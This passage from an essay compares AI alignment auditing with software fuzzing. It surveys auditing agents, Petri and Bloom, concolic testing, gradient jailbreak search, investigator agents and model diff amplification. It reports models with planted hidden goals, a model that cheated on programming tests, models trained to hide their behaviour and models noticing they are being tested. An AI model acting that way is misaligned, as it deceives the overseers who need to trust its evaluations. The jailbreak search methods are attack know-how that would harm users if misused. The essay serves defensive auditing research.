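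Running more agents also helps, though less than it would if their attempts were independent. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent, which tended to fixate on its first ideas, found a model's hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts would have had a 43 per cent chance of including a correct one, so the agents probably shared some wrong ideas, or the pooling agent missed the right answer. Anthropic had used this model while developing the agent, so the rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

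A third agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, which produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review. In fuzzing, a person can usually tell which inputs are worth reading because they cause a crash.

Petri's developers have mainly added scenarios and realism. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, brought the number of scenarios to 181. Anthropic ran each scenario once with each of two auditor models, which gave 362 transcripts per target but only two attempts at each scenario. If a model misbehaves in a scenario 1 per cent of the time, two attempts have only a 2 per cent chance of showing it.

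The new version also uses a classifier to make the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together with more realistic scenarios, this roughly halved how often Claude models said they were in a test. But opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more routine material, and some models missed or ignored them. A model can therefore score better because it didn't notice the opportunity.

The auditor in Petri, an AI testing tool, can roll a conversation back and continue it differently without repeating the beginning, much as a fuzzer can restart from a snapshot. According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish runs the target with the system prompt and software it has in real use. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in May 2026. The handover coincided with Petri 3.0.

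Petri 3.0 also connects to Bloom, which tests one chosen behaviour in depth. According to Anthropic, Bloom generates many scenarios for that behaviour and reports the share of conversations that a judge scores at least 7 out of 10. An auditor can use Petri to look for suspicious behaviour and Bloom to measure how often it occurs. But if Petri's scenarios never elicit the behaviour, the auditor won't know to test for it with Bloom.

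### Solving for an input

Petri's auditor sees the target's replies, but a harmless reply usually doesn't show how close the target came to misbehaving. Fuzzers had a similar problem with magic values, and concolic execution solved it by calculating the input. In 2018, Sun, Wu and colleagues tried the same approach on image classifiers in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*.

Many classifiers consist of neurons that add up weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron therefore acts like a branch. For example, a neuron that computes $2a - b - 1$ is off when $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, because the sum is −2. Changing $a$ to 2.1 makes the sum 0.2 and switches the neuron on. If all the other neurons must stay on or off as they were, each adds another linear inequality, and a solver can look for an input that satisfies them all.

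Sun and colleagues built a tool that runs a real image through the network, picks a condition that no image has yet satisfied, such as a neuron being on, and looks for a similar image that satisfies it. The tool then checks whether the classifier labels the new image differently. Its feedback is a kind of coverage that counts neurons instead of edges. They tested it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs.

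The method has not scaled to language models for three reasons. A network with only 100 such neurons can have up to $2^{100}$ on-off patterns, and language models have far more neurons. Language models also use smoother functions that have no clean on-off point, so the conditions are no longer linear. The solver may also return numbers that don't correspond to any word.

Faster solvers wouldn't remove the most basic difficulty, which is that new activations don't show whether a failure is any closer. In ordinary software, an untaken branch is at least code that nobody has tested.

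### Following the probability of a bad answer

Gradient search uses feedback about the failure itself instead of looking for exact solutions. The auditor chooses an unwanted answer and measures the probability that the model gives it. A 2023 method by Zou and colleagues then estimates which replacement tokens in the prompt would raise that probability most, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The fuzzer Angora works similarly, adjusting input bytes to reduce the distance between two numbers that the program compares.

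The probability can show some partial progress even when every sampled answer is harmless. But gradients describe small, continuous changes, while a token changes all at once, so the search has to run the model to find out which replacements help. The search also needs access to the weights and often produces gibberish that no user would type. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss real ones if it gets stuck or changes the wrong part of the input.

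A trained investigator model can write more natural prompts. Li, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, first trained a model to work backwards from a behaviour to prompts that might produce it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward prompts that made the target model more likely to show the behaviour. Much of the computation happens during training, and the investigator can then propose prompts for many behaviours without a new search for each.

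If the behaviour is rare, however, the investigator almost never earns a reward. Suppose one prompt causes a failure once in a million answers and another once in 100,000. If the investigator samples 100 answers to each, it will almost certainly see no failures, so it can't tell that the second prompt is ten times more likely to cause one.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets around this with a separate model that is more inclined to give the unwanted answer. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about its work, explains that samples from this model provide a smoother reward. In the simplest case, every answer $y$ that the second model writes shows the behaviour. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that it writes $y$, and $p(y)$ the probability that the target would. Then the target's total probability $P$ of showing the behaviour satisfies

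$$\ln P \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\ln p(y) - \ln q(y)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the average over the second model's answers. An auditor can calculate it without seeing the target misbehave, and can reward the investigator for raising it. Like splitting a magic value into bytes, this reward turns an all-or-nothing test into one with partial credit. The bound can be far too low if the second model writes answers that the target would never write, so a low value does not show that a prompt is safe.

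### Searching for faults that nobody planted

Transluce has also looked for natural failures. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) reported more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. The researchers used one method that evolves prompts towards a chosen behaviour with access to the model's internals, and another that generates and tests many prompts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian, and other models encouraged self-harm.

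When Chowdhury and colleagues sampled more answers to the prompts they had found, some of the behaviours appeared about 1 per cent of the time and others consistently. An auditor who has the right prompt can therefore often reproduce the failure by sampling a hundred or so answers, but finding that prompt is the difficult part.

Their search also exploited mistakes in its feedback. The first self-harm judge counted applying ice to the skin as a harmful recommendation, so the search could succeed by eliciting harmless advice. People had to review transcripts and correct the judge over several rounds. The catalogue covers only single prompts, and nobody knows how many natural failures it missed, so it doesn't provide a success rate comparable to AuditBench's.

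Gradient search and trained investigators need somebody to name the behaviour to look for. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, can sometimes suggest one. In AuditBench, one tool listed the concepts that seemed active in a model's processing. For one of the models sceptical of AI regulation, the list included AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about policy and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with one in plain chat.

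The evidence on interpretability tools is mixed. On AuditBench's easiest models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 per cent to an average of 46.9 per cent. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without the agent drawing the right conclusion. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the tool listed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Anthropic, however, found interpretability tools and a search of the training data essential for discovering its model's hidden goal. That study covered only one model with one goal, and the tools may have suited that case unusually well.

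Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* makes rare failures more frequent by exaggerating the difference between a model before and after a stage of training. If training raised the probability of a dangerous word from one in a million to one in 10,000, applying the same hundredfold increase again would raise it to about one in 100. A few hundred samples could then reveal a behaviour that would otherwise take tens of thousands to find. The auditor needs both versions of the model and some prompts on which the change shows up at all. A fault that was already present before that stage would not stand out.
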